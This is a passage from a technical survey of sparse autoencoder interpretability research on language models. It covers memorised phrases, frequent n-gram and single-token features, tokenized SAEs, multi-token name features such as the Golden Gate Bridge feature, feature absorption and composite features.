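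Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions, then scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially when the models were larger.

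They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. This supports the earlier finding that random models mainly yield simple features. But the measure doesn't account for preceding tokens. A feature that fires on "PURPOSE" only at the end of the licence phrase would score the same as one that fires on every "PURPOSE", so the results can't be used to count the phrase features in the trained models.

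### Memorised text in deeper models

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes features from the MLPs of an 8-layer model. Features in the final layer resembled those of a one-layer model, often firing on single tokens and promoting plausible next tokens. Features in earlier layers were more abstract.

One feature in layer 6 responded to "sayings, quotes, and slogans", a category of memorable phrases rather than one particular phrase. Another fired on "of" after a mention of a group of two or three people, as in "two of them". This is closer to a phrase feature, although the wording can vary. The researchers had only moderate confidence in these descriptions. They mainly sought features relevant to safety, so we can't tell from their list how common memorised phrases are.

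Later studies have used SAE features to reduce memorisation. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. In each of 100 runs, they added the direction of a randomly chosen SAE feature to the model's activations. Strong changes at any of the layers they used made the model reproduce less of the original text, but also made its writing worse. The output's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to another language model, averaged 1.9 times its normal level.

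Suri and colleagues found no particular feature responsible for the memorised openings. However, they sampled at most 100 features from about 393,000 across three layers, so they would probably have missed a feature specific to one book. Their results mainly show that a large enough disturbance interrupts exact recall.

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b further on the Enron emails, then tried to make the models reveal people's email addresses with prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". They selected the SAE features most active on 1,538 sequences containing email addresses. Intervening on SAE features reduced the share of leaked addresses from 5.15% to as little as zero, while the models kept over 99.4% of their performance on other tasks.

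An email address is a fixed sequence, but features selected in this way respond to addresses in general. They resemble the base64 feature more than the licence chain. Suppressing them can stop a model from writing a particular address without showing which features, if any, store it.

A dictionary may also leave out some evidence of memorisation. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether activations reveal that a document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. Detection worked less well with the SAE's reconstruction than with the full activations, and much of the lost signal remained in the reconstruction error. The error was also more informative than the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE. Recognising a training document is easier than reciting it, so these results do not prove that features for exact phrases are missing. They do mean that the absence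 of such features from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

Research without SAEs suggests that the chain describes only part of what happens in deeper models. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M could continue word for word. They shortened each prompt until the model departed from the original. In one example, the model preferred "politician" after "is a Pakistani", which produced a different continuation, but when given the memorised word "field" it went on to "hockey". A single output token can determine whether recitation continues, much as in the licence chain.

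They then searched for the smallest sets of internal connections that could account for this behaviour. The sets that could start a memorised passage could also continue it, but some sets could only continue one. This suggests that starting a passage requires something more than continuing it, unlike in a simple chain, where every step works in much the same way.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* says that memorised information is stored in distributed and abstract states. If so, a long passage may depend on many features that also serve other purposes, and a search for features specific to it could find none. Frequency may also matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the recitation of very frequent sequences from the recollection of rare ones in Pythia models. The licence phrase is one of the frequent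 sequences, which also give an SAE the most examples from which to learn a feature.

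## Common word sequences in GPT-2 dictionaries

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, called a unigram, bigram or trigram when n is one, two or three. Short n-grams recur far more often than long ones. A licence phrase may appear thousands of times in a training set, but "of the" appears millions of times. In *Tokenized SAEs*, first presented at a workshop in 2024, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm argue that much of an SAE's dictionary represents such common sequences.

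Most of the evidence comes from RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each SAE has 24,576 features. Dooms and Wilhelm focused on layer 8, where they expected complex features to have formed.

### Why frequent sequences take up features

An activation vector depends only on the current and earlier tokens. Every training passage starts with the same marker, so the vector at the marker is always the same. The vector at the next token recurs whenever another passage starts with that token, and the vector at the token after that recurs whenever another passage starts with the same two tokens.

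GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion bigrams and 127 trillion trigrams, most of which never occur in real text. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 n-grams that could appear in an SAE's training data over a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram. The loss weights every position equally, so a small improvement on one of these frequent n-grams reduces the loss more than a large improvement on a rare one.

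However, the repetition is exact only at the start of a passage. In a 256-token passage, the length Dooms and Wilhelm used for their own SAEs, only one vector is for a token preceded only by the marker. The argument therefore also requires later vectors to resemble those that their last few tokens would produce alone.

To test this, Dooms and Wilhelm measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for whole texts and the vectors for only the last n tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the whole-text vector well at every layer.

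Even the last token alone strongly affects the final vector. For about 38,000 prompts, they compared the final vector with the vector of each vocabulary token on its own. The best match was the prompt's last token, or a close variant such as the same word capitalized, more than 20% of the time. This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

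These results concern squared error, and Dooms and Wilhelm stress that the short version does not predict the next word as well as the full one. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, about 19% of the full vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the approximation. This remainder could include the topic of the text and everything else the model has carried over from earlier sentences. An SAE can greatly reduce its error by reconstructing the last few tokens well, even if the rest matters a lot for the model's predictions.

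Frequency may not be the only cause. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show that the sparsity penalty can also favour fixed wording over a meaning that people express in many ways. If the feature directions are at right angles, the penalty lowers each feature activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ/2 = 0.1, a fixed phrase that contributes 1 along a single direction keeps 0.9. A meaning that contributes 0.1 along each of 100 directions has the same squared length, but the SAE loses all of it. This analysis assumes an idealised SAE with perfect directions and does not cover how training finds them.

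### How many features respond to short sequences

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of RES-JB features reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. These groups overlap. A feature for "the" also fires at the end of "of the", so the 70% includes single-word features as well as phrase features.

At layer 8, researchers gave the model each token in its vocabulary alone, after the starting marker, and found that 76% of the features fired on at least one token. They then compared these tokens with the ones that activated the same features in longer texts. Among the features that a single token could activate, the strongest token matched for 39%, and at least one token matched for 66%, or half of the whole dictionary. Testing isolated tokens therefore gives some idea of where half the features will fire in real text, but little idea for the rest.

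A minority of the layer-8 features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found their behaviour more interesting and more closely related to meaning.

A clear phrase feature should respond to a longer n-gram but to no single token. It is hard to tell how many features do this because the published figures conflict. The paper reports that 24% of features respond to no single token, while the forum post by Dooms and Wilhelm reports that about 24% respond to no short n-gram at all. If both were right, hardly any feature would need a particular pair of tokens. But the post also reports that in later layers more features respond to common bigrams than to unigrams.

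Their inspection of the first 21 features at layer 8 is rougher but more direct evidence. Nine features responded to one token, such as "told" or "recipe", and four to a set of similar tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Another four involved bigrams. One of these fired on the token after "sorry" or "apologize", one on the "s" in expressions like "20s", one on numbers in brackets, and one on causal wording such as "due to". These bigram features make up about one in five of those inspected, but 21 features are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the patterns allow many different words.

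If the imbalance argument is right, an SAE should also reconstruct frequent sequences more accurately. Dooms and Wilhelm confirmed this for unigrams at layers 5, 8 and 11, and found that more frequent unigrams also activated fewer features. The effect on accuracy was weaker for the 92,000 most common bigrams, so the case for imbalance is stronger for single tokens than for phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest the effect is weaker because common bigrams consist mostly of common unigrams, which the SAE already reconstructs well.

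### A lookup table for tokens

Their remedy is to store the predictable part of each vector outside the dictionary. A tokenized SAE has a lookup table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, and adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i + w_t

Here w_t is the vector for the current token t, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The encoder does not use the table, so each feature is still computed from the full activation vector. In the invented phrase "grey lantern clause", the table would supply what "clause" contributes in any text, and the features would only need to add the difference that "grey lantern" makes.

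For GPT-2 small, the table holds 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 38.6 million numbers. The templates and directions of an SAE with 12,288 features hold 18.9 million, so adding the table roughly triples the SAE's size. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping only the most common tokens if memory is short, but they did not test this.

At layer 8, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the final accuracy of an ordinary TopK SAE 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the method on Pythia-1.4B, with 50 active features per token. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original vector.

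| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | Tokenized TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The lookup table removed 41% of the added loss at layer 12 but 22% at layer 20, so it may help less in deeper layers. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens and were still improving, though the ordinary ones did not appear to be catching up with those with the lookup table.

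A reader of the forum post asked whether the comparison was fair, since the lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a tokenized SAE with 8 features per dimension beat an ordinary one with 64. These two are fairly close in size, since the tokenized SAE has 56,401 vectors counting the table and the ordinary one has 49,152. But the training runs were short, and the ordinary SAE was improving slightly faster at the end. About a quarter of its features had directions similar to vectors in the lookup table, so a large enough ordinary SAE seems to learn part of such a table by itself.

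### What remains in the dictionary

In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token. To see what the others represented, Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity and consistency of 20 features from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Complexity ran from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

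| SAE at layer 8 | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard, tokenized | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK, tokenized | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Average complexity rose in both designs, but the averages are uncertain. RES-JB and the standard SAE have the same basic design, yet their complexity scores differ by 1.4, slightly more than the 1.3 by which the lookup table raised TopK's score. Differences in training, or in which 20 features were rated, can evidently affect the scores as much as the table does. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary.

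The tokenized dictionaries still had features for sequences of several tokens. One feature fired on "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that", another on units of length after a number, and a third on the full names of famous people, especially politicians. One would expect this from the equation, because a table indexed by a single token can't represent a feature that depends on two tokens.

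Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much text each feature needed by feeding the model longer and longer endings of the feature's strongest example until the feature fired. More features in the tokenized SAEs needed at least three tokens. A feature that needs three tokens may still not depend on their exact wording, since it could respond to the position in the text or to an earlier word.

With this method, between 10% and 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10 were dead, meaning they never fired in a way that seemed to detect anything. At worst, this was twice as many dead features as in an ordinary TopK SAE.

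Dooms and Wilhelm had earlier built SAEs that removed the token directions from the encoder's input as well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. In the comments on their post, Dooms and Wilhelm report that such features tended not to fire directly without the token directions, which made them harder to interpret.

The template for "grey lantern clause" shows one way this could happen. The full phrase scored 1, and 2 of its points came from "clause". If the encoder no longer receives the direction for "clause", the phrase scores −1 and the feature stays off. Training could make the feature fire again by raising the offset from −5 to −3, but it would then also fire on "grey lantern shop". A phrase feature therefore needs the identity of the current token even when a lookup table reconstructs that token's direction.

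### Single tokens or families of contexts

Dooms and Wilhelm think single-token features mostly reflect how common each token is in the training text. Bricken and colleagues had already explained them differently. Their smaller dictionaries contained features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as the "P" at the start of "Pattern". This puzzled them because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using its MLP.

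They concluded that the model had learned many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token, and that the small dictionaries had not yet split them. They supported this by finding several such "P" features by hand in larger dictionaries. The many features for "the" in different subjects fit the same pattern.

At layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm found that fewer tokens activated each feature as dictionary size increased, which made the larger dictionaries look more token-based. This does not necessarily contradict the previous point, because they tested each token without any context. A feature for "the" in mathematics that also fired weakly on a bare "the" could count as a single-token feature, even though it mainly represented the context.

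The two explanations may also apply to different parts of a model. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP, which doesn't have to process a token that the rest of the network can handle alone. The residual stream starts with the token's own vector, and an SAE trained on it at layer 8 has to reconstruct whatever remains of that vector, so single-token features are much less surprising there. The control with shuffled weights showed that they can also appear in a model that has learned no contextual families.

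The disagreement affects how to interpret features in smaller dictionaries. If Bricken and colleagues are right, a feature for "clause" in a small dictionary could be what remains of several phrase features that end in "clause". If Dooms and Wilhelm are right, it could be there simply because "clause" is common. Tracking individual single-token features across dictionaries of different sizes at layer 8, with whole texts as input, would help distinguish these explanations.

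### Tests on larger models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million features from six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a feature as single-token only if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest, one word and its variants filled at least 60% of its top 20 places, and the token was a complete word.

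Only 364 features in GPT-2 small met these conditions, and 91% of them were in layer 0, before attention has moved much information between tokens. Looser conditions raised the count to 7,171. These counts are 0.12% and 2.4% of the 294,912 features across all 12 layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% and 29% because they divide the counts by the size of one layer's dictionary. Calculated their way, the share meeting the stricter conditions fell to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B.

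These numbers are far below the estimates for RES-JB, even though both describe the same GPT-2 SAEs. The strict conditions leave only about 33 single-token features in the 11 layers after layer 0, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 features of layer 8. The conditions must therefore miss most of the features a person would call single-token. One reason is that they exclude any feature whose two strongest activations are about equal, even when both are on the same word.

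Cho and colleagues also tested features whose directions closely matched a token's input vector by removing them from the models' activations. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one model and SAE, this lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing comparable features did. The model therefore responds to these directions, regardless of why the SAE learned them. The test tells us less about prediction, because it measures the logit of the token on which the feature fires, and the same word rarely appears twice in a row.

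The effect also varied with how the SAE had learned its features. In LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, the token kept about the same rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. Cho and colleagues leave sequences of several tokens to future work.

Ma and colleagues did include such sequences. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from other text. They then took the unigrams, bigrams or trigrams that most activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. They classed each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, so the totals do not show how many needed a bigram or trigram.

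Many of the features that did not respond depended on stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". These are plausible phrase features in models of up to 12 billion parameters. But Ma and colleagues chose candidates that stood out in reasoning text, so their percentages don't describe whole dictionaries.

### Tables for longer sequences

Dooms and Wilhelm name extending the lookup table from tokens to n-grams as future work, but no published SAE seems to include such a table yet. The main obstacle is size. A table for the 212,000 n-grams in their layer-8 test would need about 163 million numbers, four times as many as the single-token table, and would still omit nearly every name and technical term.

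*FactorEngram* (2026) describes the closest design, a memory inside a language model that looks up the last one, two and three tokens at chosen layers. To save space, each entry holds a few coefficients instead of a full vector. The model uses these coefficients to combine vectors from a shared dictionary, adjusts the result to the context, and adds it to its activations.

An SAE with a similar memory table could reconstruct "grey lantern clause" without a feature for it. The number of phrase features would then fall even though the SAE as a whole still represented the phrase, so researchers would have to examine both the table and the dictionary.

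## Names of several tokens, and whether their features are single units

Names are fixed sequences too, but each one refers to something outside the text. The same bridge can appear in a language model's input under its English name, under a Russian one or in a photograph. A feature for "Golden Gate Bridge" could therefore respond only to the English words, or to the bridge in any of these forms. It could also be a unit that the model uses, or a bundle of simpler features (a bridge, a landmark, San Francisco) that the SAE has combined because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

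### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of this kind responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31164353 in the largest dictionary.

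The strongest activations of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge. Dooms and Wilhelm describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature as firing on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", so it covers the whole name rather than only the last token. Anthropic used a simplified tokeniser in its publication, so the examples do not show exactly where the model divides the name. At "Golden", the feature can only depend on that token and the text before it. One of the top examples mentions San Francisco just before the name. Without such a hint, "Golden" could begin many other names, and the feature might be less likely to fire before "Gate".

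Several tests suggest that the feature responds to the bridge and not only to the string. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It is therefore not strictly a phrase feature, because it does not depend on one particular sequence of tokens, though it behaves much like one in English text.

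Other names behave similarly. The texts that most strongly activate a feature for Abraham Lincoln include "lincoln", "ABRAHAM LINCOLN" and "Abe", which a tokeniser would probably split in different ways.

Templeton and colleagues checked how specific the bridge feature is by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high. Weaker ones were less specific and included text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model they were studying began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature influences the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal activation levels.

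It was harder to measure how often the feature fails to fire on texts that mention the bridge, because the grades cover only texts on which it fired.

### Words and names assembled at the last token

Experiments without SAEs suggest that models form representations of whole words and names, even though tokenisers often cut words into pieces that mean little by themselves. In Llama-2-7b, "northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" takes two tokens when capitalised and four when not.

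Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested what information about these pieces the model's activation vectors retain. At every layer, they trained separate linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the current token, the next one and each of the three before it from the vector at a single position. They then applied the probes to 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly.

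At the last token of the prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens, including earlier ones in the same name, did not show this drop. It also occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, and the results for Llama-3-8b were similar. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

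The template for "grey lantern clause" matched traces of all three words in the vector at "clause". If the model erases these traces, an SAE feature in a later layer has to match a direction for the whole name instead. However, a probe trained on ordinary text can also fail because the model has moved the information to another direction, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone.

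The researchers turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

score = (drops inside the sequence − drops outside it) / (2n + 1)

A drop is the decrease, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token. Each position contributes two drops, for the tokens one and two places back, and the last position contributes a third, for its own token. In "Cal", "g", "ary", a drop for "Cal" at "g" lowers the score of the pair "g", "ary", because "Cal" is outside the pair, and raises the score of the full name.

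Feucht and colleagues used this score to divide up 500 Wikipedia articles and obtained about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7b and about 900 for Llama-3-8b. Multi-token words or named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama-2-7b sequences but only 5% of the Llama-3-8b sequences. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, so more words are already single tokens, and its sequences included longer expressions, such as "thank you for your understanding". For Llama-2-7b, the method recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, so it is more useful as evidence that the model groups tokens than as a way to list the groups.

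Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token comes to represent the word. They first compared 10,000 English words with nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. At the last token, a classifier that looked at the four most similar vectors told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy at the second-to-last token was only 61%, so the difference between words and nonwords appears mainly once the word is complete.

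They then took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model was supposed to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. The method worked from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. It failed from every layer for the remaining 22.6%, so the model may have no single representation for them.

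Kaplan and colleagues suggest that attention first gathers the pieces of a word and that the MLP then retrieves the whole word from an "inner lexicon" stored in its weights. For 85% of the words they examined, an MLP added a vector that promoted the whole word before the word became readable in the residual stream.

Busigin and Pinter's later study, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), supports the two steps but disputes the retrieval. They split words that are normally single tokens so they could compare the result with the model's own vector for the intact word. Llama-2-7b reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of an early attention layer at "or" in "poor" into the run for "error". In pairs like this one, copying moved the result 53% of the way towards the word the output came from. The effect was about one-eighth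 as large for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

When the two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the output of the following MLP again closed 53% of the gap. As the researchers scaled this output up from zero to its normal size, the reconstruction improved smoothly, with no sudden jump. This fits better with a calculation that combines the pieces than with a lookup of stored entries. They found the same two stages in twelve models, but their method excludes any word or name that has no token of its own.

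All these experiments show that information about a whole word comes together at one position, but not that it lies along one direction there, as a single SAE feature would require. The vector that makes a model repeat a name could be a sum of several features. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to showing a single direction. It derives one for each concept from the model and tests whether replacing it has the expected effect on behaviour, though a direction that passes this test may still be the sum of simpler ones.

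### Why a sparsity penalty favours merging

Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary can represent a name without having a single feature for it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. This may help explain why they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although the model could list them all. A single feature can also stand for a combination that the model represents in parts.

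Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always fire together at strength 1. An SAE can give each feature its own entry or use a single entry, also of length 1, that points halfway between them. By Pythagoras, the sum of the two directions has length √2, so the single entry has to fire at √2 to reproduce it.

| | Kept apart | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 2 | 1 |
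| Active features (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Smallest possible error | 0 | 0 |

The merged version is better or equal in every row. The reduction in sparsity penalty grows with the number of parts, since k such features have a total penalty of k when kept apart and √k when merged. For a name with four attributes that always occurred together, merging would reduce the penalty from 4 to 2.

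Most attributes also occur separately, however. The SAE then needs entries for A alone, B alone and the combination, and the first two must stay off when both attributes are present. A single encoder layer can do this with the templates A − B, B − A and A + B − 1. When both attributes are present at strength 1, the first two templates give 0 and only the third is positive.

The third entry could instead have represented a rare feature that the dictionary lacks. With the standard loss and λ = 0.2, the merged entry lowers the loss by about 0.11 each time A and B occur together, while an entry for a rare feature of strength 1 lowers it by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. The merged entry therefore lowers the total loss more if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature. Concepts vary in frequency by far more than that, so a dictionary can contain composites of common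 features instead of rare features.

This offers a second explanation of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that larger dictionaries come closer to a set of fine-grained features that the model has. Under the second explanation, the model has fewer and simpler features, and larger dictionaries have room for more of their combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time.

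Feature directions alone don't show whether the feature for a name of several tokens is a single unit. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest, and the features with directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio. These directions could be similar because the model uses the places in similar ways, or because each contains the same San Francisco component.

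### General features that go silent

The sparsity penalty discourages simpler features from firing alongside composites, which makes the composites more harmful. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this using first letters, for which the correct answer is always clear. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the small open model Gemma 2 2B. In one of these SAEs, a feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead.

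The model can still name the first letter of "short", and the researchers traced this ability to the word's own feature. That feature's direction is about one-fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, so the word's feature had absorbed part of the general one.

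A toy example shows that the sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four entries on artificial vectors built from four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature fire only when another, more common one did. The common feature's entry stayed off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's entry pointed along the sum of both. When both features are present, this lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to √2, the same reduction as before.

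Every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption. Shi and colleagues report that mean absorption rates reach about 0.35 and rise with dictionary size and sparsity. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that a linear probe classifies correctly. It probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly takes over.

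All the words in these tests were single tokens, so the rates do not carry over to names of several tokens. The same mechanism could still affect such names, since every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is also a mention of a bridge. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that fires on all of them except "Lily" because "Lily" has its own feature. A researcher who used a general bridge feature to find text about bridges might likewise miss mentions of some of the most famous ones.

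Absorption supports the composite reading, because the "short" feature includes first-letter information that the model uses for a separate purpose. But first letters are a favourable case for this reading, since every word has one and it has little to do with the word's meaning. Absorption therefore does not show that the features for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra are also combinations.

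Changing only the training objective can also reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) adds a term that rewards consistency between samples. In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, it consistently had the best scores for absorption and for overlap between feature directions, in a comparison that included Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The language model was the same throughout, so at least some absorption must come from the SAE's training.

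### Taking large dictionaries apart

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether larger dictionaries contain entirely new features or only divide existing ones more finely, using dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added each feature of a 1,536-feature dictionary, one at a time, to a 768-feature dictionary and measured the reconstruction error. They counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary.

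| Features from the larger dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 657 new features | 628 | 29 |
| 879 features with a close match | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the new features improved the smaller dictionary. Most of the others made it worse, because it then counted the same information twice. The 0.7 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge, but the two groups clearly behave differently.

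One of the new features fires on "make sure", so it is probably a phrase feature. Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, a feature for words such as "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.589 higher on text where the "make sure" feature was active than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.293 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore seems to lack information about the phrase, which suggests that a small dictionary is not always a rough summary of a large one.

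Leask and colleagues also found that some features with close matches resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, as a composite would. To examine this, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It treats each direction as an activation vector and rebuilds it from a smaller set of shared parts. They rebuilt the directions of 49,152 features from 2,304 parts, using about four for each feature.

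The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The feature for Android, the operating system, split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a broader test, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of one feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled features that ordinary SAEs of a similar size had learned directly from the original model.

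These results show that many features share interpretable components, but they are weaker evidence that a name is only the sum of its parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include what is specific to each name. A famous German scientist could also be Max Planck, but the multiple-choice test would rarely reveal this ambiguity because the four alternatives were random features rather than other physicists.

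In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry, but argues that blended features cause problems when researchers use them to steer a model. His method trains the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, and penalises the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average tendency of features to fire together by 7.5%. A measure of how well text descriptions fit the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%.

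The gains are modest, and some of the new features are narrower. A single feature for "let" became three, one for suggestions such as "Let's go", one for transitions such as "Let me now turn to", and one for giving permission. Discouraging composite features can produce features that depend more on the surrounding phrase.

### Atomic features and the limit on active features

Neither stitching nor meta-SAEs can show whether the simple features would return in a still larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that they should. They assume that every vector f(x) is a sum of a few atomic features:

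f(x) = A z(x)

The columns of A are the features' directions, and z(x) lists their strengths, at most K of which are above zero. If the inputs cover the possible combinations well enough, no dictionary of any size can represent every vector exactly with fewer than K features at a time. Any dictionary with fewer features than A needs at least 2K at a time to represent some vectors exactly.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, and must call it a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". From this reasoning, they conclude that SAEs with a suitable sparsity should recover the most common atomic features first and keep them as the dictionary grows.

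They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one, so most features persisted instead of splitting. Some features split and then came back, such as one for text starting with "a". The table shows how often it fired on text starting with three letter pairs.

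| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

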